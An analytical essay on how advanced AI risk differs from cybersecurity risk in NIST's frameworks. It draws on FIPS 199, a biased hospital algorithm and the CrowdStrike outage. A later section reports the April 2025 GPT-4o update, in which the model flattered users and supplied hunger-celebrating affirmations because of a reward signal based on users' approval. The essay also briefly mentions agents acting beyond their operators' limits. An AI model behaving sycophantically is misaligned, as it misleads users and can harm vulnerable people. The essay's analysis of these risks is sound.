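# How advanced AI risk differs from cybersecurity risk, and what the differences mean for risk frameworks

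## The two frameworks and the claim that one can model the other

Cybersecurity risk comes from depending on computers. For example, a thief might copy customer records, a gang might lock a hospital out of its own files, or a flood might ruin a server room. AI risk comes from building or using artificial intelligence, and ranges from a hiring program that marks down women to a highly capable model that helps someone make a weapon. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Department of Commerce agency that publishes standards and technical advice for industry and government, has written general guidance on both.

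NIST first issued its Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) in 2014 and released version 2.0 in 2024. It published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023, under a mandate from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Both frameworks sort desired results into a few broad functions, then into categories and subcategories. This shared structure is convenient for a company that already runs a cybersecurity programme, but using it for both depends on AI risk being similar enough to cyber risk for the same kind of framework to work. That assumption is weakest for advanced AI, meaning general-purpose models near the limit of what anyone can build, and the agents that companies make from them, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

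On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in documents other than statutes. The lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that, for now, the new term covers the same systems as the existing statutory definition of AI.

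### What a voluntary, outcome-based framework is

"Voluntary" means that NIST itself does not require anyone to adopt the framework. *The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0* (NIST, 2024) notes that some organisations adopt it because government policies and mandates require them to.

"Outcome-based" means that the framework describes results for an organisation to achieve without prescribing how to achieve them. For example, CSF outcome PR.DS-11 is that the organisation creates, protects, maintains and tests backups of its data. A bank might do this with duplicate data centres in two cities, while a dentist might keep an encrypted drive in a safe. NIST publishes practical advice separately, through online examples and references to catalogues of controls (specific safeguards, such as password rules), so it can update the advice without changing the framework.

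The AI outcomes have the same structure. Under MANAGE 2.4 in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), an organisation has mechanisms, and people who know it is their job, to override, disengage or switch off an AI system whose performance or results do not fit its intended use. The organisation again chooses how to achieve this. This outcome is harder to check than the one for backups, though. Someone can test a backup by restoring a file from it, but can check MANAGE 2.4 only once the system's intended use is settled. Settling that is simple for a program that reads X-rays and much less simple for a general-purpose model that people use for almost anything.

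The CSF has six functions. Govern covers strategy, roles and oversight, Identify covers knowledge of the organisation's assets and the risks to them, and Protect covers safeguards. Detect, Respond and Recover cover finding an incident, containing it and restoring what it damaged. The AI RMF has four functions. Govern covers policy and responsibility, Map covers the setting in which people will use a system and whom it could affect, Measure covers testing and tracking risks, and Manage covers what the organisation does about them, including whether it goes ahead with the system. NIST concedes that the field lacks agreed metrics for Measure. Under both frameworks, each organisation largely sets its own risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to bear.

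NIST plans a formal review of its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) by 2028. According to a note in the web edition, the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those deletions would probably remove a category on workforce diversity from the Govern function, but they would leave the framework's four functions in place.

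### The vocabulary of risk

NIST defines AI risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how serious its consequences would be. A threat is anything that might cause the event, such as a burglar, a careless employee, or a storm. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the threat do damage, such as an unlocked door or an outdated program. Much of cybersecurity consists of matching threats to vulnerabilities and fixing the vulnerabilities that matter.

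"Hazard" is a safety engineering term for a condition that can lead to harm without an attack, such as a worn brake or a slippery floor. NIST also draws on safety engineering. Its AI RMF includes a standard definition of safety: under defined conditions, a system should not lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. It also refers AI developers to transport and health care for methods. Cybersecurity was therefore not the only model for the AI RMF, though it is the one whose layout is easiest to recognise.

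Information security protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. In a hospital, confidentiality fails when an outsider reads patient records, integrity fails when someone alters a dosage in them, and availability fails when staff cannot open them.

### The argument from analogy

Nobody needs a philosophical theory to copy a table of contents. But the decision to reuse a framework implies an argument, and the argument is easier to examine when somebody writes it down:

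1. The CSF suits cyber risk.
2. AI risk resembles cyber risk in the relevant respects.
3. Therefore a framework of the same kind suits AI risk.

This is a standard argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form. One domain (the source) is similar to another (the target) in known respects, and the source has a further feature, so the target has that feature or one like it. Here cyber risk is the source, AI risk is the target, and the further feature is that a voluntary list of outcomes is a good way to manage the risk. Arguments of this form support their conclusions to varying degrees, but even a good one can have true premises and a false conclusion.

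The claim that the CSF suits cyber risk should be treated with some caution. In the CSF, NIST reports that many governments and other organisations have used earlier versions successfully. This is evidence of adoption, but NIST gives no figure for attacks prevented or losses avoided. For the AI framework, NIST left the evaluation of effectiveness to future work. The argument can still hold if "suits" means only "is the best tool organisations have", but its conclusion is then limited to that meaning too.

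Most of the dispute concerns resemblance. Counting similarities and differences cannot settle it, because some of each have no bearing on the conclusion. Textbooks offer the guideline that more differences make a weaker analogy, and David Hume held much the same view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the problem with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", for swans, and "is congruent with", for line segments, share all their formal properties. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so.

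British case law, another of the encyclopedia's examples, is a better model for a dispute about precedent. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held a manufacturer of ginger beer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. The manufacturer had a duty of care because the harm was foreseeable and the consumer had no opportunity to examine the product before it reached her. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair caused a lift to fall. But the principle did not apply when a defective crane injured a workman who had been able to examine it and knew about its defects. The precedent covered the lift but not the crane, even though a lift is much more like a crane than like a bottle of ginger beer, because the duty depended on the victim having had no chance to examine the object that caused the harm.

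Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, gave this intuition a structure in 1966. She distinguished an analogy's "horizontal" relations, the similarities between corresponding items in two domains, from its "vertical" relations, which connect features within one domain. The fact that Earth and Mars both have moons is a horizontal relation. Any link between having a moon and supporting life is vertical, and without that link, the moons are no evidence of life on Mars. Hesse concluded that an analogy is unacceptable if the known differences include properties or causal relations that are essential in the source. The encyclopedia calls her insistence on causes too strict, because it would rule out analogies in mathematics and those based on strong correlations, but considers the condition on the right track.

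AI risk and cyber risk both involve software, large companies and embarrassing incidents. These are horizontal similarities in Hesse's sense, and they are of little use until we know what makes a voluntary list of outcomes a sensible way to manage cyber risk. Plausible answers are that an organisation can say what it is protecting, bears a good part of the loss when protection fails, can estimate how likely trouble is, and can usually restore what it has lost. If the CSF depends on one of these features and AI risk lacks it, the analogy is weaker. Differences in features the CSF never relied on need not affect the precedent.

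Bartha (2020), one of the main contemporary writers on analogy, agrees with the philosopher John Norton that there is no universal formal schema for analogical reasoning. Judging which similarities and differences between the two fields are relevant therefore requires facts about how security teams and AI developers work.

### Form, method and content

NIST could borrow the form of a cybersecurity framework, its method, or its content. A difference between AI risk and cybersecurity risk can undermine one of these without affecting the others, so the test for each alleged difference is whether it undermines the form, the method, or only the content.

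A framework's content is its particular controls and metrics. Restoring last week's backup of a misbehaving AI model, for example, doesn't help if the backup has the same fault. The framework then needs only a different outcome under the same heading, and MANAGE 2.4, which covers switching off an AI system, is roughly that outcome.

The two frameworks differ in method, meaning how they assess risk. Under two CSF outcomes, ID.RA-04 and ID.RA-05, an organisation records how likely threats are to exploit vulnerabilities and with what impact, then uses the result to decide what to deal with first. Suppose a benefits office runs a model that wrongly refuses claims from one group of applicants, with no intruder and no flaw that one could exploit. An assessor looking for a threat and an exploit would have nothing to record, so the assessment would never reach the stage of choosing controls, and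 better controls would not help. NIST appears to have noticed this problem, and by 2023 the AI RMF had already departed from the CSF, its model, on this point. In the closest AI RMF outcome, MAP 5.1, the organisation starts from expected use, past use and incident reports, and records the likelihood and size of each impact, good or bad, without reference to threats or vulnerabilities.

The framework's form is its layout of functions, categories and outcomes, addressed to an organisation that chooses its own targets. This form would fail, and adding a subcategory would not help, if there were an AI harm that no organisation could reduce by achieving its own outcomes. This could happen, for example, if one developer's restraint achieves nothing while its competitors carry on.

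Failures of content, method and form are not equally serious. Security specialists often replace controls, and NIST expects the practices behind each outcome to vary between organisations, so a failure of content is only weak evidence against the precedent. A failure of method is more serious, though NIST can keep the headings and change the way it assesses risk under them. If the form fails, the cybersecurity model was the wrong starting point. The categories are not always easy to separate. For example, a missing metric is a gap in content if somebody can devise one, and a failure of method otherwise.

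### NIST's own list of differences

NIST explains why it considers AI different in Appendix B of the AI RMF, "How AI Risks Differ from Traditional Software Risks". It begins by noting that the risks of both AI and traditional software can be bigger than a single enterprise, spread across organisations and affect society, so it does not claim scale alone as a difference.

NIST then lists fourteen risks that it considers new or increased, several of which concern data. The data behind a system may misrepresent the setting where people will use it, and there may be no true answer to check against. AI systems depend on data more heavily than other software does, and their data are larger and more complex. The data can also go stale or become detached from their original context. Because AI systems can aggregate data, they raise privacy risks.

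Others concern the model itself. Deliberate or accidental changes during training can fundamentally alter how a system performs. Systems may contain billions or even trillions of decision points. Pre-trained models, which one organisation trains and others adapt, can add statistical uncertainty and make bias and reproducibility harder to manage. Large pre-trained models have emergent properties, which are abilities or behaviours that nobody specifically trained for, and it is harder to predict how these will fail. AI systems are also more opaque.

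AI systems may also need more frequent maintenance as the world changes and no longer matches their training data. Standards for testing them are underdeveloped, and except in the simplest cases, developers cannot document their practices as they would for conventional software. It is hard to decide what to test. Side effects are difficult to predict or detect except through statistical measures. The remaining entry is the environmental impact of the computing.

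NIST adds five things that the guidance available before 2023 could not do:

- manage harmful bias adequately;
- confront the risks of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other material;
- deal comprehensively with attacks on machine learning, such as evasion (inputs that an attacker crafts to make a model err), model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) and membership inference (working out whether a given record was in the training data);
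- account for the complex attack surface of AI systems, meaning all the points at which someone could attack them, or for "other security abuses enabled by AI systems";
- consider the risks of third-party AI, of models that developers trained for one field and then adapted to another, and of uses that the developer never intended.

The appendix is a weaker case against the cybersecurity precedent than its length suggests, mainly because NIST compares AI with "traditional software", and cyber risk covers more than software. The CSF's assets include facilities, services and people, and ten of its outcomes concern suppliers. Security teams already work with suppliers' products that they cannot inspect, so an opaque model from another company may alarm them less than it would a programmer who is used to reading source code. The attacks on machine learning in the list use new techniques, but they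 are still attacks, and cybersecurity routinely expands to cover new ones.

The entries on testing are the part of the appendix most likely to pose a problem for the method, because an organisation that cannot decide what to test cannot complete the assessment on which everything else depends. NIST evidently saw no problem with the form. In the same appendix, it notes that the AI RMF shares features with its cybersecurity and privacy frameworks, and that such frameworks are often built around a core of functions, categories and subcategories.

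Two dangers that now dominate discussion of advanced AI are missing from the list. The first is catastrophic misuse, such as using a capable model to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. The phrase about security abuses comes closest, but it hardly suggests harm on that scale. Under the framework's main text, however, development and deployment should stop safely where catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can sufficiently manage them. The second danger is an AI agent that takes significant actions nobody told it to take. The entries on emergent properties and side effects are related, but they describe a difficulty of prediction rather than a system that acts on its own initiative against its operator's limits. MANAGE 2.4 would apply to such an agent, but only after somebody noticed what it was doing.

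## Harms that confidentiality, integrity and availability do not describe

NIST lists harmful bias first among the problems that earlier guidance could not manage adequately. Cybersecurity guidance misses it because security teams look for losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the same terms the CSF uses in its data security outcomes. An AI system can do serious harm without any of these losses.

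### How the three properties organise security work

The clearest worked example is NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually known as FIPS 199. NIST wrote it under the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, and it is mandatory for US federal agencies, except for classified information and national security systems. Private companies can use it voluntarily.

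An assessor begins with the types of information that a system holds, such as medical or financial records. For each type, the assessor judges how much harm would follow from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability, and rates each one:

- Low means a limited effect. The organisation still performs its main functions, though noticeably less well, and any harm to individuals is minor.
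- Moderate means a serious effect. People may suffer significant harm, but nobody dies or suffers a life-threatening injury.
- High means a severe or catastrophic effect. The organisation cannot perform at least one of its main functions, for example, or people may die.

The result is a security category (SC), which FIPS 199 expresses as a set of three pairs:

SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

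A whole system takes the highest rating for each property from all the information it holds, a rule that NIST calls the "high water mark". One of NIST's examples is a power plant whose control system distributes electricity to a large military installation:

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor readings | Not applicable | High | High |
| Administrative records | Low | Low | Low |
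| Whole system, by the highest ratings | Low | High | High |
| Whole system, after the managers' adjustment | Moderate | High | High |

The managers raise the confidentiality rating at the end because an outsider could do more damage with details of the control system than with the administrative records.

According to *FIPS 199*, a guide from the compliance vendor Knox Systems, the highest of the three ratings becomes the system's overall level. That level determines which minimum requirements apply under a companion standard, FIPS 200, and which baseline of controls the agency takes from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. For example, every system needs backups, but a moderate or high system also needs a second site where the agency can resume work.

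NIST had a practical reason to start from impact. Ed Roback, then chief of its Computer Security Division, explained in Nextgov's *NIST releases draft security standard* (2003) that every federal system faces some threat and that the threat changes daily. An agency that starts from impact can decide how well to protect a system without first predicting who will attack it. This approach should appeal to anyone assessing AI risks, because their probabilities are often hard to estimate.

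NIST's FIPS 199 acknowledges in a footnote that running programs need protection too, but agencies normally rate only the information, on the assumption that its ratings cover the worst case for the whole system. This simplification is reasonable for a payroll database, where the main dangers are that someone steals, alters or locks up the records, but less reasonable for a program that can harm people through its own decisions.

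### The health-care algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program of this kind. Large US health systems and insurers used it to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex needs extra help from nurses and more primary care appointments. The case is good evidence of how such a harm can arise, but the data come from 2013 to 2015, so it is not good evidence of how hospitals choose patients now.

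The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one large academic hospital. The algorithm used insurance claims from one year to give each patient a risk score for the next. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers compared the scores with the patients' health, using diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs.

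Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions on average (4.8, compared with 3.8 for White patients). They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

The cause was the developers' decision to use the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for the patient's need for care. The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, for example, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so accurate cost predictions understated how ill Black patients were. The researchers suggest that poverty, distrust and doctors' behaviour all reduced the care that Black patients received.

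To measure the effect on admissions to the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation estimated who would have qualified, but not how much healthier the extra patients would have become. The study covers only one hospital, and its measure of illness depends partly on diagnoses. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, so doctors may have missed more of their illnesses, in which case the true gap was larger.

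Human review did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band. Changing the target of the prediction worked better. Adding a forecast of chronic illnesses to the model cut the bias by 84%, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary from a US health-care foundation.

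If the hospital had applied FIPS 199, it would probably have rated confidentiality moderate or high, because the system held diagnoses. It would probably have rated integrity high, because a falsified score could deny care to a seriously ill patient. It might have rated availability low, since enrolment could wait a few days. The hospital would then have restricted access to the claims, logged every change to the scores and kept backups.

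If all these controls worked perfectly, no outsider would read a record, each score would be exactly what the model produced, and doctors could always open the system. The same Black patients would still miss out. The assessor would have noted that a wrong score could hurt a patient, but only as a reason to prevent tampering. The harm required no tampering, and the procedure gives the assessor no reason to check whether the untouched scores are any good.

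### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST has a wider list for AI. The AI RMF names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- valid and reliable: the system meets the requirements of its intended use and keeps doing so;
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment;
- secure and resilient: it maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability, and can withstand unexpected events;
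- accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone is answerable for them;
- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means;
- privacy-enhanced: it respects people's autonomy, identity and dignity, including their control over facts about themselves;
- fair, with harmful bias managed: its developers and users deal with discrimination and other inequitable effects.

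The three security properties cover half of one entry. Confidentiality overlaps with privacy, but privacy is broader. For example, a retailer's AI system might infer that a woman is pregnant from shopping records the retailer is entitled to hold. The retailer then knows something she chose not to tell it, even though nobody disclosed a protected record.

The hospital's algorithm had two of the other weaknesses. It was unfair, and it was a valid forecast of cost but not a valid measure of need. NIST treats validity as a necessary condition for the other characteristics of trustworthiness, and it calls "highly secure but unfair systems" undesirable.

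NIST warns that improving one characteristic can make another worse. An explanation of an output may reveal personal data behind it, so interpretability can conflict with privacy. A simple model is easier to understand than a complex one but may miss real patterns, so interpretability can also reduce accuracy. Some privacy techniques blur or remove details of individual records. When a minority group has few records, this can hide the patterns the system needs to make good decisions about that group, so privacy can conflict with both accuracy and fairness.

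Obermeyer and colleagues quantified a conflict of this sort in the hospital study. They trained new algorithms on different targets and looked at the patients each one placed in about the top 3%. The patients chosen by predicted total cost accounted for 16.5% of all spending, and 14.1% of them were Black. The patients chosen by predicted chronic conditions accounted for 12.1% of spending, and 26.7% of them were Black. A hospital has some reason to prefer the first algorithm if it cares mainly about its budget, but a strong reason to prefer the second if it cares mainly about illness.

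Security properties can conflict too. A strict login rule protects patient records from strangers but may delay a doctor in an emergency. The high water mark still usually works, because protecting one property more than necessary mostly adds expense and inconvenience. It would not work for NIST's seven characteristics, because an organisation cannot resolve a conflict between privacy and accuracy by demanding the highest level of both. NIST offers no formula for these choices, which it says depend on the values at stake and need a transparent justification.

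A system can also become untrustworthy without changing. In *Call for Comments AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) criticised a draft of the AI RMF for concentrating on the mechanics of AI systems. Its example was a model trained before the COVID-19 pandemic on data such as commuting patterns or purchases. The model might have worked perfectly until the pandemic changed people's behaviour, after which its errors could fall mainly on the groups whose lives had changed most. A security team that checked whether anyone had altered the model would not detect this problem.

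### Whether integrity can cover biased outputs

A defender of the three properties can reply that a biased score is an integrity failure. The statutory definition of integrity is already broader than keeping hackers out, since it covers "improper information modification or destruction" and includes authenticity. A model of integrity that David Clark and David Wilson proposed in 1987 also supports this reply. In their model, an organisation states what makes its data valid and allows only operations that keep them valid, which covers honest errors as well as malice. An accounting system, for example, can reject any transaction whose debits and credits do not match.

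On this view, the hospital could have written a validity rule such as "patients with the same score must be equally ill on average, whatever their race". An engineer could have tested that rule, and the test would have caught the bias. The reply is therefore right that the word "integrity" could be defined to cover this kind of bias.

Protecting the integrity of the scores requires a rule for which scores are correct, and the idea of integrity does not help an engineer write that rule. Accountants agree that debits must equal credits, but nobody had a comparable rule for a patient's need for care. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that a developer could reasonably have chosen to predict total costs, avoidable costs or chronic conditions, and the choice nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. People also disagree about which measure of fairness is correct.

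Ordinary integrity tools are of little use here, because most of them compare a system's current state with an approved earlier one. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, shows whether the file has changed. Access rules stop unauthorised staff from changing it, and a backup restores the approved version. The hospital's approved model was biased, so a hash would have confirmed that the biased model was running unaltered, and restoring a backup would have undone any unauthorised attempt to fix it.

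Stretching the term "integrity" also makes it less useful to security teams. When a monitoring system reports an integrity failure, a team currently knows to look for improper changes and whoever made them. If the same report could also mean that a developer chose a poor proxy years earlier, the team would first have to work out whether the problem needs a security investigation or a statistical analysis.

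A validity rule is even harder to write for a general-purpose model. The hospital's algorithm produced one kind of number for one purpose, and researchers could compare that number with medical records. A chatbot may give legal advice, write poems and summarise scans. A developer can write validity rules for some of these tasks, but no single rule covers them all.

The original meaning of integrity still applies to AI. Secretly inserting misleading examples into training data improperly modifies information, and stealing a model breaches confidentiality. NIST lists both among common security concerns for AI, and security teams can handle them without a new definition.

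### Proposals to extend the three properties

Security specialists have long known that the three properties are incomplete. In 1998, Donn Parker proposed adding three more, which were possession (or control), authenticity and utility. If a thief takes an encrypted disk and cannot read it, the owner has lost possession but not confidentiality. A forged invoice may be unaltered but not authentic. If a company encrypts its records and loses the key, the records are intact and present but have no utility.

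Security thinking therefore includes more than the three properties, but Parker's additions do not describe the hospital's problem either. Utility comes closest, since the scores were a poor guide to illness, but they were still quite useful to an organisation that wanted to predict its spending. Parker's six elements describe the condition of information, and a score can satisfy all of them while directing help away from the people who need it most.

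Federal security guidance already counts harm to people outside the organisation, so critics are wrong to claim that cybersecurity protects only the organisation's own assets. Under FIPS 199, agencies consider harm to individuals, from loss of privacy to loss of life, and apply the ratings in the context of the national interest. *Selecting security control baselines*, a section of the guidance on SP 800-53, also includes harm to the nation.

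These documents cover harm to a broad range of parties, but only from a narrow range of causes. An individual's injury counts if it follows from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. In their abstract of FIPS 199, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, Ross and Swanson (2004) describe the relevant causes as "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction". The guidance recognises the kind of harm suffered by a patient who missed out on care, but it does not cover the cause, because the hospital's staff were authorised to use the algorithm and used it as its manufacturer intended.

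### A failure of method

Adding fairness as a fourth entry in the security category would improve the procedure somewhat. An assessor could rate the impact of unfair scores as high, and the rating would draw managers' attention to the issue. NIST's scale of low, moderate and high works as well for this harm as for a data breach.

But FIPS 199 is for deciding how strongly to protect something a system already has. Medical records are normally confidential until someone leaks them, so an organization can rate the harm of a leak and choose safeguards against it. The hospital's algorithm was never fair. Before anyone could protect its fairness, someone had to compare its scores with patients' health and discover that the scores were biased. Adding a fourth entry would not provide that test, and neither would more access controls or backups.

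The difference therefore breaks the method of assessment as well as the content because, as in the earlier example of the benefits office, the assessor never gets as far as choosing a control against bias. It does not break the form, because organisations could have reduced this harm by meeting outcomes of their own. The manufacturer could have changed what its algorithm predicted, and the hospital could have checked the scores or stopped using them.

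The AI RMF already addresses fairness and bias in MEASURE 2.11, under which an organisation evaluates both and documents the results. MEASURE 2.7 covers security and resilience separately. The objection is therefore more serious for an organisation that relies on its security ratings to assess AI than for one that follows the AI RMF. However, NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) is under revision, and the White House's instruction to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion leaves some doubt about how much of the guidance on bias will remain. If NIST removed MEASURE 2.11, MEASURE 2.7 would not cover fairness and bias in its place.

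## Harm without an attacker

The hospital's algorithm harmed patients although nobody attacked it. Cases like this suggest a general argument against the cybersecurity precedent:

1. Cybersecurity methods presuppose an adversary.
2. Much of the harm from AI involves no adversary.
3. Therefore cybersecurity methods miss much of the harm from AI.

The second premise is easy to accept, because a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in reply to a sincere question can do harm without an attacker. The first premise does not match NIST's instructions for assessing cyber risk, although it sounds plausible because news about cybersecurity is mostly about hackers.

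### Four kinds of threat source

Those instructions are in NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), usually known as SP 800-30. A "threat source", in the guide's terms, is either someone who means to exploit a vulnerability or a situation that may exploit one by accident. There are four types:

| Type of threat source | Examples | What the assessor rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | A criminal, a disloyal employee, a hostile state | Capability, intent and targeting |
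| Accidental | An administrator's mistake | Range of effects |
| Structural | A worn-out disk, a software failure | Range of effects |
| Environmental | A flood, a power cut | Range of effects |

The assessor rates an attacker's capability, intent and targeting, each on a five-point scale from very low to very high. Capability covers expertise, resources and opportunities. Intent covers what the attacker wants to achieve and how much they care about staying hidden. Targeting covers how far the attacker has singled out the organisation being assessed. For example, a teenager who defaces any website he can get into would score very low for intent and targeting. An intelligence service that spends a year studying one power company and its suppliers would score very high for both.

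A flood has no intent to rate, so for the other three types of threat source the assessor estimates likelihood from historical evidence or other data. The assessor also rates the range of effects, which is roughly the share of the organisation's computing resources that the event would involve. The remaining steps are the same for all four types. The assessor judges how likely the event is to cause harm once it has begun, combines this with the likelihood that it begins, and considers the result alongside the size of the harm. NIST points out that different threat sources can cause the same event. A server might go offline because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an honest mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure.

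NIST is not unusual in this. The Software Engineering Institute (2010), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divided operational cyber risks into the actions of people, failures of technology, failed internal processes and external events. Only one of the thirteen subclasses is called "Deliberate".

The first premise has some support. The glossary in NIST's guide defines "cyber security" as the ability to defend the use of cyberspace from cyber attacks, which leaves out floods and mistakes. Security specialists evidently think of their field as defense against attackers, even though their risk assessment procedures cover much more than attacks.

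### The CrowdStrike outage

The outage of 19 July 2024 shows how large a cyber incident can be without an attacker. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a product that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent Windows machines a routine update that morning to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and the update crashed them.

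CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crashes to a missing input value. Falcon's sensor, the part that runs on each computer, compares activity there with patterns that CrowdStrike sends out. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a new type of pattern with 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This caused no harm for five months because every pattern of that type had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the sensor never needed the missing value. In July, one of the new patterns required a specific match in the 21st field. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of its list into other memory and crashed Windows.

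The program that checked patterns before release missed the fault because it was also built for 21 inputs. CrowdStrike also did not release such updates in stages, though doing so might have confined the crashes to a small group of machines. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, a news report on the outage. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included machines at hospitals and airlines, whose services were badly disrupted. By 29 July about 99% of the sensors were online again.

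An assessor following NIST's guide could have recorded this risk. CrowdStrike could have listed a programming mistake as an accidental threat source, or a software failure as a structural one. A hospital could have listed its dependence on CrowdStrike as a vulnerability. The harm was a loss of availability, which security teams already plan for.

CrowdStrike could also fix the problem without considering an attacker. It now checks the number of inputs when it builds the sensor, stops the sensor from reading beyond the end of the list, tests every new pattern, and releases patterns in stages. It describes the original scenario as "now incapable of recurring". Harm without an attacker is easier to manage in this respect, because security teams can seldom be so confident about attackers. Attackers may respond to a safeguard by waiting, choosing a weaker target, spending more or trying another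 method, which NIST calls "threat shifting".

### Practices that need an adversary

Several familiar security practices depend on an adversary. The most important is detection. Many detection tools look for unauthorised activity, such as a login with a stolen password, or for techniques that known attackers use. Security teams also exchange "threat intelligence", which *Evaluation of Comprehensive Taxonomies for Information Technology Threats* describes as mainly information about what adversaries are doing. Neither practice would help a team notice that its own approved software had started to give bad advice.

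Attribution means working out who carried out an attack, which helps a defender infer what the attackers want and which attacks to expect next. When there is no attacker, the investigator has to look for a faulty design or decision instead, as CrowdStrike did. Deterrence has a similar limit. The threat of prison may put off a hacker, and the threat of a lawsuit may make a software company more careful, but neither affects a programming error that nobody has noticed.

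The response to an attack also has a natural end. The team removes the intruder, closes the way in, restores what the intruder damaged and returns to normal. If the organisation's own approved system is causing the harm, there is nobody to remove, so the team needs some other test of when the incident is over. An outage is over when the computers work again, but it can be much harder to tell when an incident involving a chatbot is over.

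### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company did not estimate how many of them came to harm.

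OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as a combination of several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One of the changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably added to the sycophancy.

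Before the release, some expert testers reported that the updated model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's standard tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The release process included no test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI decided to trust the users' approval and released the update on 24 and 25 April.

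Over the next two days OpenAI monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Nobody did anything unauthorised. OpenAI's staff designed, tested and approved the update, users clicked buttons that OpenAI had provided for the purpose, and the model that answered them was the one OpenAI had meant to release. An investigator would have found no stolen password or altered file. Willison (2025), a software developer, compared OpenAI's explanation to a good outage postmortem, except that the incident was a personality bug. The incident closely resembles CrowdStrike's, in that both companies sent out a routine update after tests that lacked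 the one check that mattered. But the fault was less obvious than a crashed computer, because people who tried the sycophantic model had mostly approved of it.

The CSF would have helped with some parts of this incident but not others:

| CSF outcome, in brief | Would it have helped? |
| --- | --- |
| PR.AA-05: limit what each person can access and do | No. Everyone involved had the right permissions. |
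| ID.RA-07: manage changes and assess their risks | Only with a test for sycophancy. OpenAI reviewed the change and approved it. |
| DE.CM-09: monitor software and its data for potentially adverse events | Only if someone monitored the model's answers or users' complaints. The software itself ran normally. |
| DE.AE-08: declare an incident when events meet set criteria | Only if the criteria included bad behaviour by the model. |
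| RS.MI-01: contain incidents | Yes. Changing the system prompt did this. |
| RC.RP-05: restore services and confirm that they work normally | Yes, once OpenAI had decided what "normally" meant. |

Neither of the two detection outcomes mentions an intruder. "Potentially adverse events" could include a chatbot that encourages someone to starve, and a company that read the phrase that way would have had a good chance of catching the problem. But companies have little reason to read it that way, because the CSF is about cybersecurity risk. Restoring the old version worked because that version did not have the same fault.

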